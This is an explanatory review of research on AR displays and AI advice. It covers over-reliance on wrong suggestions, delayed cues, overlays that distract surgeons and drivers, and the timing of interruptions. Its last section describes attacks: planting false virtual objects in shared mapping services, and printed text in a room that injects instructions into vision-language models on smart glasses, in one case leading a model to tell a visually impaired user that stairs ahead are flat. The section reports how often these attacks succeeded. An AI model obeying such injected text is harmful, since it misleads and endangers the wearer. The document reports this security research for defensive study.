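The AI gave no reasons. Participants didn't know how accurate it was, and after the practice trials they never learned whether a choice had been right. Everyone did eight trials in each of four conditions.

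| Measure | X-ray, no AI | X-ray with AI | Minimap, no AI | Minimap with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, out of 1 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average time | 13.8 s | 13.0 s | 11.8 s | 12.1 s |
| Over-reliant trials, out of 8 | – | 1.41 | – | 0.72 |
| Under-reliant trials, out of 8 | – | 1.63 | – | 0.84 |

Participants chose better with the minimap than with the X-ray view, whether or not they had advice. The scores exclude trials in which someone ran out of time, which happened 38 times with the X-ray view and 17 times with the minimap, so the real gap was probably a little larger. With the X-ray view, right suggestions raised the median score by 0.20 compared with no advice, and wrong ones lowered it by 0.16. With the minimap, neither kind of suggestion made a significant difference.

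The X-ray view's one clear advantage was that participants were better at locating the machine. After each choice the display went blank, and participants pointed to where they thought the machine was. The median error rate was 8% with the minimap and zero with the X-ray view. Some minimap users had picked a good machine without knowing where in the building it was.

Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the four conditions, although their scores did, so they apparently didn't notice how much worse they chose with the X-ray view. Wrong AI advice raised confidence in *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), where 54 people judged factual claims at a monitor. Their average confidence rose from 5.22 to 5.79 out of 7, with no significant change in accuracy.

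In interviews, 22 of the 32 participants said that with the minimap they first chose for themselves and then looked at the AI's suggestion. With the X-ray view, participants often started from the suggestion and compared the other machines with it. The average decision times fit this account. Advice shortened them by 0.7 seconds with the X-ray view and lengthened them by 0.3 seconds with the minimap.

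Liu and colleagues also suggest that the X-ray view may make people think less. They subtracted the time that X-ray users spent finding the first two machines, which left 11.2 seconds for the decision, compared with 12.1 seconds for the minimap. But they made no such deduction for the minimap, where people also need a moment to find the machines. X-ray users could also start judging the first machine while looking for the second. The difference of less than a second is therefore weak evidence that X-ray users thought less.

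### How much over-reliance chance would produce

A person can pick the machine that the AI wrongly suggested without having paid any attention to the AI. To allow for such coincidences, Liu and colleagues worked out what would happen if someone chose at random. In a block with three wrong suggestions, a random choice matches each of them with a probability of 1/4:

3 × 1/4 = 0.75 over-reliant trials

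They count a trial as under-reliant if the person rejects a suggestion and picks something worse. After a suggestion of the best machine, any of the other three is worse. After a middling suggestion, only the worst machine is, and nothing is worse than the worst. This gives

5 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 4.25 under-reliant trials

Participants had 1.41 over-reliant trials with the X-ray view, nearly twice the random figure, and 0.72 with the minimap, just below it. Under-reliance was far below 4.25 in both conditions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the X-ray view's main problem was over-reliance.

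But a random chooser is a poor standard for people who can see distances and queues. A better comparison is someone who ignores the AI and chooses as well as participants did without it. Let p be that person's chance of picking the best machine, s the chance of picking one of the two middling machines, and w the chance of picking the worst. If the AI's middling suggestions fall on either middling machine equally often, the expected number of coincidental matches is

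2 × s/2 + 1 × w = s + w = 1 − p

For a random chooser this is again 0.75. The person's score, p + s/2, limits p but doesn't determine it exactly. The X-ray median without AI, 0.66, puts 1 − p between 0.34 and 0.68, and the minimap median, 0.88, puts it between 0.12 and 0.24.

By this standard, participants followed wrong advice at least twice as often as they would have by coincidence with the X-ray view, and at least about three times as often with the minimap. These figures are rough because they combine medians with averages, but they suggest that wrong advice did influence minimap users, contrary to what the random baseline implies. Each person received only three wrong suggestions, so the test of their scores could easily have missed a modest effect.

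By the same method, someone who ignored the AI while using the X-ray view would be expected to have 2.4 to 3.4 under-reliant trials. Participants had 1.63, so they did use the advice, and it prevented some errors as well as causing others. Even so, they had almost twice as many under-reliant trials as with the minimap, whereas simply deferring to the AI more would have led to fewer.

The main difficulty was therefore telling good suggestions from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, quotes a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the distinction. By that definition, people relied on the AI less appropriately with the X-ray view, and over-reliance was only half of the problem.

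### Whether leaning on the AI was a mistake

With the X-ray view, participants scored 0.66 on their own and 0.70 when they combined the AI's advice with their own judgement. The AI scored 0.75, so someone who followed every suggestion would have done better than the participants did. That person would also have been over-reliant in three of the eight trials, the most possible. Participants don't know the right answer, so a policy that produces a lot of over-reliance can still be the best one available to them.

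With the minimap, the opposite policy was better. People who scored 0.88 on their own would have lost 0.13 by always following the AI.

Participants can't have reasoned this way in any detail, because they did not know the AI's accuracy and seem to have misjudged their own. Some said that distances, queues and routes were hard to judge with the X-ray view, which is a sensible reason to take advice. The benefit also depended on the AI's accuracy. If right suggestions add 0.20 to the score and wrong ones subtract 0.16, advice lowers the score on average once fewer than about 44% of the suggestions are right.

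It is harder to say whether AR itself caused the poor choices. One difficulty with the X-ray view had little to do with showing advice in place. The figures in a queue often overlapped, so participants could not count them. In the example above, hiding one of the three people at the nearer machine cuts its apparent time from 75 to 60 seconds, making it seem faster than the machine that takes 65. The options in a trial could differ by as little as 10 seconds, so one hidden figure could make the slower of two machines look faster.

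Second, a machine just behind a wall looked close even if the way there was long. With the X-ray view, 15 participants considered distance first and 11 the queue, whereas with the minimap 14 considered distance first and 15 the queue. The researchers also placed all four machines in a trial at the same straight-line distance from the participant so that they would look alike. This controlled the comparison, but it meant that a machine's apparent distance didn't help participants choose. In a building where the nearest machine is usually the quickest to reach, the X-ray view would probably do better.

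A number above each machine would have solved the counting problem. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing numbers with human figures in future but did not test this, so their results can't separate the effect of showing advice in place from the effect of hiding the information needed to check it. A few participants said the lifelike presentation made the suggestions seem more trustworthy, a reason more specific to AR. Others said the X-ray view was unfamiliar, a problem that practice might reduce.

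The difficulty of checking advice is a plausible explanation because it also affects reliance outside AR. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations kept people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Spatial displays may work the same way. If so, a display should help when it makes the evidence easy to see and do harm when it shows the recommendation clearly but leaves the evidence hard to read.

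### Wrong instructions from a language model

Participants in the coffee study never found out when the AI was wrong. Rejc's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, examined what happens when people can catch an assistant's mistakes as they work. Participants mixed coloured liquids on a laboratory installation with six vessels, pumps and sensors, built to resemble an industrial machine. They wore a HoloLens 2, which showed the instruction manual in one window and marked the relevant parts of the machine. A language-model assistant answered their questions from the manual, in speech and in a chat window.

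In the first study, 18 people had only the manual and another 18 also had the assistant, which gave accurate guidance. In the assistant group, trust barely changed, from 3.48 out of 5 before the first task to 3.51 after it. Participants in this group who reported more trust also reported less mental workload, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.71 across the three tasks. The assistant may have reduced the workload for those who trusted it, or people who found the work easy may have credited the assistant.

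The second study had 18 new participants, who all used the assistant. In the first of their three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps. Rejc had written these errors to sound plausible and did not tell the participants about them, but anyone could detect them by looking carefully at the machine or the manual. The manual was correct, and the relevant page appeared beside the chat window. The assistant made no errors in the second and third tasks.

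Eleven of the 18 participants followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. In total, participants followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions, or 39%. The share fell from 44% for the first wrong instruction to 33% for the third.

| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Before | After task 1 (with errors) | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed at least one wrong instruction (11 people) | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
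| Followed none (7 people) | 2.98 | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.17 |

Trust fell after the task with errors and did not recover during two tasks without any. It fell furthest among those who avoided every error, presumably because they had noticed the errors. But with groups this small, the difference between the two patterns of trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

Rejc also compared the two studies. After the first task, trust averaged 3.51 in the first study, where the assistant had been accurate, and 2.63 in the second, where it had made errors. Nearly half of this 0.88 gap existed before the task, when trust averaged 3.48 in the first study and 3.08 in the second. It is fairer to compare the changes. Trust rose by 0.03 in the first study and fell by 0.45 in the second, a difference of about half a point. The studies took place several months apart with different participants, but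 the errors are still the most likely cause of the difference.

Rejc also found that people who trusted the AI more followed more wrong instructions (a rank correlation of 0.59), and takes this as a sign that trust makes people vulnerable to over-reliance. However, this analysis uses trust ratings collected after the task, when those who had caught the errors had good reason to lower theirs. Before the task, the ratings of people who caught the errors and those who didn't differed by only 0.16 points, compared with 0.75 afterwards. Noticing errors may therefore have reduced trust, which would explain the results at least as well as Rejc's interpretation.

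Following wrong instructions was also correlated with poorer performance (−0.76). In the first task, the 11 people who followed at least one wrong instruction got 69% of the steps right, and the others got 94%. Carrying out a wrong instruction presumably counts as a wrong step, so the 1.9 wrong instructions these 11 people followed on average would account for about 12 of the 25 percentage points. The rest came from other mistakes, some of which may have resulted from following the wrong instructions. The same people also did worse in the later tasks, when the assistant was always right (89% against 96%, then 77% against 87.5%). They may have been less careful or less skilled with the machine, which would explain both their over-reliance and their poorer performance.

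The headset also tracked where people looked. Those with more trust looked longer at the chat window and less at the manual, which Rejc interprets as less checking. Both correlations were weak (magnitude about 0.33). Judging by the p-values, the analysis treated each person's three tasks as separate observations, 54 in all, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Following wrong instructions had no significant relation to where people looked. In the task with errors, people who followed at least one wrong instruction looked at the manual for 333 seconds on average, and those who followed none looked at it for 289 seconds, so the second group didn't avoid the errors by spending longer with the manual. A long look can mean careful checking or confusion. Sun and colleagues found that the relation between eye movements and people's reported effort and confidence changed depending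 on whether they had right advice, wrong advice or none.

If trust falls mainly when people notice errors, unnoticed errors should have little effect on it. *Can I Trust You?* (2024) reports a result consistent with this from training in extended reality (XR), which includes both AR and VR. Seventeen trainers of medical first responders, from three European countries, used an interface where an AI proposed changes to a training scenario. The researchers varied whether the scenario was stressful and whether the trainees' biosignals were consistent with it. Most trainers did not reject the wrong suggestions, and their trust in the misleading interface did not fall as expected.

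The participants were professionals judging advice in their own field, so expertise alone did not protect them. But 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate fall in trust. The study also didn't compare a spatial display with a flat one, so it can't show whether the display contributed to the result.

### When the right cue arrives late

A cue can also mislead because it is late. In *User Performance and Trust with Network-Connected Augmented Reality Head-Worn Displays*, published in July 2026, Furuya, Gottsacker and colleagues measured how much a delay matters when people use the cues in different ways. Twenty people wore a see-through headset in a room with a desert landscape projected on the walls. Ten pairs of virtual people walked back and forth around them. One person in each pair had a red armband and the other a blue one, and the headset drew a red diamond above the one with the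 red armband. Participants had to turn through a full circle and click on everyone with a red armband as quickly and accurately as they could.

The diamonds were on time, 750 milliseconds late or 1,500 milliseconds late. The delay affected only the data about where the virtual people were, so the diamonds stayed steady when participants turned their heads. Someone walking at 1.5 to 2 m a second covers 1.1 to 1.5 m in 750 milliseconds, so the diamond could easily be over the wrong member of a pair. No AI was involved, but a slow object detector or a distant server would produce the same kind of delay.

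Furuya and colleagues told participants how to use the diamonds instead of letting them decide. Participants used only the diamonds in some trials, only the armbands in others, and in the rest looked first at one and then confirmed with the other. The experiment therefore shows the drawbacks of each strategy, but not which one people would choose.

With the longest delay, participants who relied only on the diamonds missed red team members and wrongly clicked on blue ones at rates approaching 10% each. With the other three strategies, each rate stayed below about 2.5%. These percentages are shares of all 40 people in a condition, and each team had only 20 members, so participants who relied only on the diamonds missed nearly one in five red team members and wrongly clicked on nearly one in five blue ones.

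Participants who looked at the diamond and then confirmed with the armband did not take significantly longer than those who went by the diamond alone. Looking at the armband before the diamond was slower than the reverse. Furuya and colleagues think this is because the diamonds are easy to see and their movement helps people find the person underneath.

Participants' ratings of trust fell with each increase in delay. They also made more errors, but did not rate the task as significantly more difficult. In a second experiment with the same people, the diamonds froze for a third or half of the time and then caught up. Participants trusted the display less when it froze for half of the time, although they were no slower and made no more errors than when it froze for a third. They gave all their ratings at the end, with each condition labelled, which may have encouraged them to rank the conditions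 by how faulty they looked. If people act on such impressions, they may stop using a display that still helps them.

The difference from the coffee study is how much work it took to check a suggestion. There, the armband was just below the diamond, so a glance was enough. In the X-ray view, participants had to count overlapping figures and trace a route through the building for each of the four machines, all within 20 seconds.

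People can follow wrong advice even when it is easy to check. Rejc's participants had the correct page next to the chat window and still followed 39% of the wrong instructions. Unlike participants in the diamond study, they had not been told to check. No experiment has varied both the instruction to check and the ease of checking, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Remedies and where researchers have tested them

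Based on Furuya and colleagues' results, the best-supported remedy in AR is to remind people to check the cue against the scene. The reminder helps only if people follow it, and they may be less likely to do so after a hundred correct cues than in a half-hour experiment.

Another option is to make people decide before they see the advice. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a part of an interface designed to make people think before they accept a suggestion. The evidence comes from studies of screen-based interfaces. Rejc's review reports that showing a recommendation straight away can increase over-reliance, while asking people for their own judgement first leads them to evaluate the advice more carefully. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that such functions have benefits but often reduce usability and satisfaction.

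Liu and colleagues recommend testing AR that asks people to choose before showing them the AI's suggestion, but have not done so. Their task would have left little time for this. With the X-ray view, people took 13.8 seconds to decide without advice, which would leave about six seconds to see the suggestion and reconsider. Their first choices would also have been fairly poor, and anyone who stuck to them would not have benefited from the AI, which did better on average.

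The closest thing to a test in AR is the condition in which participants looked at the armband before the diamond. This order was slower than the reverse and did not reduce errors any further. But the diamonds were visible throughout, so participants may not have formed an independent judgement first.

A display could also show how uncertain the AI is. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this and place all such work at desktop computers. They left uncertainty out of their own displays to keep the comparison simple. Their numbers do allow an estimate of what it might achieve. Suppose the display marked exactly the three wrong suggestions as doubtful, and people using the X-ray view followed the other five and chose for themselves in the doubtful cases. If they chose as well as usual, their score would be

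(5 × 1 + 3 × 0.66) / 8 ≈ 0.87

This is almost the score people reached with the minimap. It is a best case because real confidence scores are sometimes high for wrong answers and low for right ones.

Telling people that the AI scores 0.75 on average would help less, because it doesn't show which suggestions to doubt. People with the X-ray view could still use the average to decide to follow the AI, and people with the minimap to rely on themselves, if they knew how well they did unaided. However, participants' confidence ratings suggest that they didn't know this. Accuracy information can also backfire, as in a study cited in Rejc's review, where it increased reliance on an AI even when the AI's accuracy was fairly low.

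The comments about lifelike suggestions led Liu and colleagues to propose plainer ones where over-reliance would be dangerous. Older research gives this idea little support. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that the realism of the image did not directly influence trust in the display, but the realism may have been of a different kind. In a related experiment, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel searched for camouflaged targets in terrain drawn at two levels of realism, whereas in the coffee study it was the advice and the queues that looked lifelike. To test the proposal directly, researchers would have to show the same suggestion once as a plain symbol and once as a lifelike object, with the queues equally easy to count.

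The last proposal is to let people switch between the X-ray view and a map. When both displays were tested in a headset, people chose better with the map but knew better where to go with the X-ray view. A system could therefore show the map until the wearer has picked a machine and then mark that machine in the building. Liu and colleagues recommend smooth transitions between the displays, but their participants never used both for the same choice. In the robot study by Tornberg and colleagues, people who could switch freely mostly stayed in the AR mode. Coffee drinkers might likewise stay with the X-ray view, especially since people felt no less confident with it, so the system may have to open the map automatically.

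## What overlays do to attention

An overlay can do harm even when it is accurate, timely and correctly placed, because it can cover something important or draw the eye away from it. A cook reading a correct label may not notice that the pan behind it is boiling over.

### How a correct overlay can hide something

The simplest problem is *occlusion*, in which the overlay lies between the eye and an object. An overlay that appears at distance d covers an object of height H at distance D if its own height is at least

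h = H · d / D

Suppose a car's windscreen display shows text that appears 3 m in front of the driver. A block of text 10 cm high (1.7 × 3 / 50 ≈ 0.10 m) covers a pedestrian who is 1.7 m tall and 50 m away. An opaque block in a passthrough headset would hide the pedestrian completely, while text on a windscreen or see-through glasses would only reduce the contrast between the pedestrian and the road. If the text adds as much light as comes from the road behind it, that contrast falls by half.

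*Clutter* makes things hard to find even when nothing covers them, because every overlay competes for attention. *The Impact of Navigation Aids on Search Performance and Object Recall* (2025) describes a search task with up to 24 targets, for which the designers chose uniform vertical arrows because they thought an earlier style would have been too confusing with so many targets.

*Attention narrowing*, also called attentional tunnelling, means people keep attending to a cue at the expense of everything else. Some aircraft displays draw a tunnel in the sky for the pilot to fly through. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) reviews research suggesting that these tunnels make pilots miss more unexpected events, and that graphics such as a runway outline, which line up with real features, reduce the problem.

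*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something unexpected in plain sight while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people count the passes in a ball game, and about half fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, insist that the object must be truly unexpected, because people who know something may appear keep some attention free for it. A strict test therefore yields only one observation per person, so a convincing study needs many participants.

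### Searching with highlights and guides

People react to a static object in under a second if it is within about four degrees of where they are looking, but further out it can take 5 to 110 seconds, according to *Assistive Visual Cues for Visual Neglect Patients* (2026). They react within a second to moving objects up to 20 degrees away. A highlight that moves or stands out from its surroundings can therefore save a lot of searching.

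People pay less attention to whatever an overlay doesn't highlight. In the 2001 experiment with camouflaged targets, cues helped military personnel find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones.

A guide that marks where to walk can have a similar effect. Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *On the Go with AR*, had 24 people wearing a HoloLens 2 walk through an indoor area eight times. They looked for 12 glowing gems, six physical lamps and six virtual copies. On half the walks, they had to stay inside a virtual green ring that moved along the path at 0.92 m a second. The researchers covered about two thirds of the walls with virtual material on half the walks. On every walk, a virtual Godzilla 1.9 m tall stood in a side passage. After each walk, participants said whether they had seen anything noteworthy.

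Eight of the 24 people never noticed Godzilla. Of the 16 who did, 15 first noticed it on a walk without the ring. The ring had no significant effect on how many gems people found, so a study that measured only the search would have missed this difference in noticing.

The ring may have worked partly by changing where people faced. Participants turned their heads less when they followed it, and those who noticed Godzilla had turned their heads more. The HoloLens 2 shows virtual objects in only part of the wearer's view, so Godzilla may never have appeared on the display for some participants. A physical figure of that size would have been visible from the corner of the eye.

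Kim and colleagues also report that fewer people first noticed Godzilla when the overlays were dense. This result is less secure because they don't give the counts, and no split of 16 people between two equally likely conditions produces their test statistic of 5.33 (12 against 4 gives 4.0, and 13 against 3 gives 6.25). Dense overlays did make people turn their heads more, which suggests that they had to search harder.

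What people notice in AR seems to depend heavily on which objects their task makes relevant. In earlier studies, people who searched only for virtual objects remembered their physical surroundings poorly. When Kim and colleagues included physical gems in the search, participants found more of the physical gems and remembered physical and virtual objects about equally well. AR therefore does not always draw attention away from the physical world.

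### Surgeons with AR guidance

Hults and colleagues reviewed four experiments that tested whether AR guidance makes people miss things during simulated or filmed operations.

| Task | People | Unexpected object | Noticed with AR | Noticed without AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an endoscope in a model cadaver | 32 surgeons and trainees | A screw or a misplaced optic nerve | 1 of 15 | 12 of 17 |
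| A similar task | 50 surgeons and trainees | A screw | 8 of 25 | 15 of 25, with guidance on a second monitor |
| Finding a bulging artery in a model head | 50 students and junior doctors | A surgical clip | 10 of 30 | 9 of 10 with no guidance, 4 of 10 with guidance on a separate screen |
| Watching a film of an operation | 73 surgeons and trainees | A swab at the edge of the picture | 12 of 49 | 7 of 24 |

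In the first experiment, the AR display helped surgeons steer more accurately but also hid a complication. The difference in noticing is very large for such a small study. Hults and colleagues point out that the two objects were present together, so a surgeon who saw one had reason to look for others. It is also unclear which of four increasingly specific questions was used to judge whether a surgeon had noticed. These faults make the exact rates doubtful, but they applied to both groups and are unlikely to explain a gap between 1 in 15 and 12 in 17.

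It is less clear whether the position of the guidance matters. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, a review, notes that overlays can distract from important events even when perfectly aligned, and suggests placing guidance beside the surgical view. The second experiment in the table supports this, though its result was barely statistically significant. In the third, guidance on a separate screen did about as much harm as guidance on the image, so following guidance may take attention wherever it appears.

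The fourth experiment found no effect of AR, perhaps because participants only watched and did not handle the equipment. Workload did have an effect. Only 3 of 39 people who had to count instrument movements noticed the swab, compared with 16 of 34 who had no set task.

AR also benefits surgeons and surgical trainees. In *Visual marker-based augmented reality for intraoperative ultrasound in minimally invasive surgery*, surgeons located 26 anatomical targets, such as tumours, with and without an overlay that removed the need to compare two monitors. Their gaze moved between the monitors 1.8 times per target with AR and 8.4 times without it. They were no faster with AR, taking 23.8 seconds compared with 22.1 without it. *The Role of Augmented Reality in Surgical Training* cites a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 434 participants, in which trainees who practised keyhole surgery with AR scored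 higher on two standard skill scales and reported less workload than those trained conventionally.

### Drivers with head-up displays

A head-up display projects information into the driver's view of the road. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard tested what drivers miss while reading from one. On a closed test road, 24 people followed a car at 56 km/h, about 150 m behind it, and read text messages aloud from the display. They also had to report the lead car's upper brake light, a child-sized dummy at the roadside and a small grey target in the same position. Each driver had six of these events with each message length and six with no message, for a total of 144 per condition.

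| Text on the display | Missed | Reported late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 144 | 1 of 144 |
| One line | 9 of 144 | 5 of 144 |
| Two lines | 14 of 144 | 5 of 144 |
| Three lines | 15 of 144 | 7 of 144 |

Drivers missed about 9% of events while reading, compared with 3% otherwise. The differences between one, two and three lines of text were not statistically significant. Drivers also noticed objects later, reporting them at an average of 46 m away without text and 35 m away with three lines, which at that speed leaves 0.7 seconds less to react. The distances come from only 58% of eligible events, because glare and poor sound spoiled many recordings.

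Drivers missed 32 of the 192 brake lights straight ahead but none of the children at the roadside. The researchers had expected more misses at the roadside. They suggest that a child matters more to drivers, but timing is another likely reason. Reading a three-line message took more than seven seconds. The brake light came on for only about two, while the child stayed in view until the car had passed.

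De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard had gaze data for 38 missed events. In 33 of them, the driver's gaze seemed to rest on the missed object, usually the brake light, but the driver may have been reading the text, which lay over the same part of the view. These misses are not inattentional blindness by the strict definition, because the drivers knew what to watch for. Drivers might miss more in ordinary traffic, where nobody has told them to expect a brake light.

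The study compared reading with not reading, so it can't show whether a head-up display is worse than a phone or a dashboard. Research on pilots comes closer to answering that. In an early NASA study, two of eight pilots using a head-up display failed to see an aircraft on the runway. In a later simulator study, pilots saw identical symbols either head-up or on the instrument panel, and they reacted more slowly to an unexpected aircraft when the symbols were head-up.

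A head-up display can keep drivers' eyes on the road when it shows information they need anyway. In *Interaction Design of Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays*, a master's thesis written with Volvo, Allander and Hassan (2026) had 20 Volvo employees drive on real roads with and without navigation arrows on the windscreen. The arrows cut the share of time drivers spent looking at the centre screen from 8.0% to 3.8%, and drivers' ratings of their workload fell from 28.9 to 17.7 out of 100. But Allander and Hassan did not count missed events, and the brake lights show that a driver can face the road and still miss what happens there.

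An overlay can also direct attention to danger. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which boxes drawn around pedestrians or braking cars made drivers less likely to overlook them. An overlay's content therefore matters at least as much as its position, because a box around a pedestrian helps with driving while a text message takes attention away from it. But the box helps only with hazards the system detects, and the search experiments suggest it could draw attention away from the others.

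### A writing assistant on a virtual second screen

Overlays can also slow people down when nothing dangerous is nearby. In *Crossing Realities Has a Cost*, Gemici, Bashar and colleagues (2026) had 18 people edit documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language, with help from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The assistant appeared in a window on the same monitor, on a second monitor, or on a virtual panel that participants saw next to the monitor through a Quest 3 headset.

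An earlier version of the panel, tested with 18 other people, was slower than both desktop set-ups. Users had to turn their heads to activate it and press a virtual button by hand to send text back. In the new version, users kept the same mouse and keyboard throughout. They moved the cursor across an orange bar to reach the panel, and any text they selected there went straight to the clipboard.

Even so, the three writing tasks took 34% to 44% longer with the AR panel than with two monitors. People were slower to resume work after each switch between document and assistant. The assistant's replies took about eight seconds in both setups, so waiting for them does not explain the difference. Gemici and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the delays in resuming work and report a difference of 1.276. If these are natural logarithms, which would fit the overall slowdown, the delays were e^1.276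 ≈ 3.6 times as long with the AR panel.

The researchers attribute much of this to crossing between a physical and a virtual display. A simpler explanation for part of this may be that two monitors are unusually convenient. In their data, switching on a single monitor took about 3.1 times as long as with two, nearly as long as with AR, even though nobody crossed into a virtual display. In the AR condition, participants also had to read the physical monitor through the headset's cameras.

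Even so, eight of the 18 people ranked the panel first, compared with nine for two monitors, and they were not significantly slower with it than with a single monitor. It could therefore suit someone who has no room for a second screen. Gemici and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, using AR for things people only glance at, such as an outline or an agent's progress, and keeping text that people copy back and forth on the desktop.

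### Help that nobody asked for

The writers in that study chose when to consult the assistant. An assistant that speaks or displays something unasked has to choose the moment itself. A simple rule is to interrupt if

p · L > C

where p is the probability that the wearer needs the information now, L is the loss if it comes too late, and C is the cost of the interruption. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that a pan will boil over, which would take 300 seconds to clean up. If an interruption costs the cook 10 seconds, it should speak, because 0.2 × 300 = 60. With the same probability, a tip that would save 5 seconds is worth only one second and should wait.

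C is the hard part because it changes from moment to moment. It is small while the cook waits for water to boil and large while they carry the pot. *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* (Janaka, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) lists what such a system has to take into account: whether the wearer is walking or standing still, whether they are alone or in conversation, and how busy they are. Motion sensors and microphones can help with the first two. Mental load is harder to infer, partly because researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire that gives one score for everything a person was doing. Software trained on such scores cannot distinguish the load caused by walking from the load caused by messages, so it may hold back messages for the wrong reason.

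The paper illustrates the effect of bad timing with invented but plausible numbers. Someone walks down a corridor with obstacles while answering messages on AR glasses. In a crowd, showing every message at once lets the person handle 2.9 messages a minute but notice only 86% of obstacles. Holding messages until the person stands still raises this to 96% but reduces the messages handled to 0.9 a minute. In this example, each extra message a minute lowers the share of obstacles noticed by five percentage points. An adaptive system could switch between the two policies, but if it needs 40 seconds to recognise the crowd, messages will still be arriving when the person meets the first obstacles.

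Janaka and colleagues argue that current evaluations would overlook such a failure. Most studies test one fixed situation in a single session, so they miss what happens when the situation changes. They also tend to measure each task separately. With *GlassMessaging*, an earlier system for smart glasses, people sent messages 40% faster, but their error rate on a simultaneous physical task was 3.4% instead of 0.9%. Janaka and colleagues propose plotting both tasks on one graph, which would show whether a display improves the overall result or merely shifts effort from one task to the other.

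Single sessions also can't show how people respond to repeated bad interruptions. The paper proposes a test that runs over at least three sessions and includes a deliberately mistimed message. Researchers would measure how often people override the system after that message and whether the rate later falls. The paper reports no experiment that uses this test. The test would be expensive to run, and its results would depend on how researchers weigh a missed obstacle against a delayed message.

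Assistants can avoid most of these errors by waiting for a request, if asking is easy. *Augmented-Reality Based Assistive Systems for Critical Medical Procedures* (Javaheri, 2025) compared two ways of controlling a surgical AR display by voice during simulated operations. People finished every task faster and reported less workload when a language model interpreted their speech than when they had to use fixed commands. But a surgeon who hasn't noticed a screw won't ask about it, so waiting for requests fails when an interruption would be most useful.

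## Overlays that deceive the wearer

The text messages in the driving study were genuine and did harm only by distracting drivers. A false overlay can harm even a wearer who is paying full attention. If a headset labels a jar of peanut sauce "sesame", a careful cook may believe the label and serve the sauce to a guest with a peanut allergy.

### Where false content comes from

The false label can get onto the jar in four ways:

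- The AI system makes an honest mistake, as the pantry detector did with the pet food.
- The application contains malicious code that draws the label.
- Another person puts the label there, in a virtual scene that several people share.
- Someone places misleading text or objects in the room, and the AI system repeats what they suggest.

The wearer sees the same label in all four cases. Cheng, Tian and colleagues, in *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks*, give the example of a driving application that shows the wrong signal over a traffic sign. The driver may slam on the brakes whether the cause is malice or a mistake.

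A detector that mislabels 1% of jars by accident will mostly mislabel harmless ones, and a wearer can learn which objects it confuses. An attacker needs to mislabel only the jar where a wrong label would cause harm.

Malicious code can get into an application without anyone breaking into the headset. *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that an outside company supplies to an application's developer, for instance to collect usage statistics. The component could legitimately request the positions of surfaces and objects in the room. Hidden code in it could then draw false objects using the same functions as ordinary applications, without access to the camera images. The researchers wrote the deceptive applications for their experiment themselves and did not build the whole attack, so their results show what such code could do to a wearer, but not how easily someone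 could get it onto a headset.

### False objects in a shared scene

Two people's devices need a common map to show the same virtual object on the same desk. An online service stores this map, which consists of visual features of the place and their 3D positions, along with the virtual objects people have added. A device sends camera images to the service, which matches them with the map and returns the objects for that location. The service treats the images as evidence of where the user is, but a picture of the place can provide much the same evidence when the user is elsewhere.

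Slocum, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *That Doesn't Go There*, tested this weakness in two Google services and in Mapillary, a street-mapping service owned by Meta, using only an ordinary user's permissions. With one of the Google services, they made 16 attempts to plant an object at each of six places without going there. A phone user at the real place then saw the object in 56 of the 96 attempts, or 58%. The results ranged from 1 of 16 in a garden, where honest users also had trouble placing objects, to 16 of 16 at an outdoor barbecue. When the real place had changed since the picture was taken, for example because there were new objects on a desk, the user still saw the planted object in 48 of 96 attempts.

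The same weakness also lets an attacker retrieve virtual objects from a place without being there. The researchers succeeded in 76 of 96 attempts when the scene had not changed. An outsider could, for example, read a virtual note that someone had left on an office wall for colleagues.

Mapillary, which builds its map from photographs that the public uploads, accepted all 15 series of photographs that the researchers submitted with false positions. It also added a stop sign to its map after they edited one into photographs of an empty street. An object detector had identified the fake sign as real, and the error then reached everyone who uses the map.

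To show a possible consequence, Slocum and colleagues swapped the positions of a field and a gas line, so that a sign reading "safe to dig" appeared beside the underground pipe. The sign appeared only in a viewer they had built, because Mapillary had no public AR display. They ran all their tests in closed sessions or with test accounts and told both companies about the results. No unsuspecting person saw the false content, so the experiments didn't test whether a construction worker would trust the sign over the visible pipes. The services may also have changed since 2023.

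### Text in the room that misleads the model

A vision-language model may treat words in the camera image as part of the wearer's request. An attacker could exploit this by putting up a piece of paper with instructions written on it, without access to any device or service.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, placed printed text in real rooms, took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses and gave the photographs to 12 models. In one scenario, a visually impaired person near a staircase asks whether the way ahead is safe, and the text leads the model to answer that the ground is flat. The table shows how often the text produced the answer the attacker wanted.

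| What the wearer wants | Average of the 12 models | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether the way ahead is safe | 49% | 100% |
| An analysis of the scene | 34% | 100% |
| The direction of the exit | 37% | 100% |
| A description of a person | 25% | 92% |
| A summary of a poster or notice | 12% | 31% |
| Help with written material | 7% | 35% |

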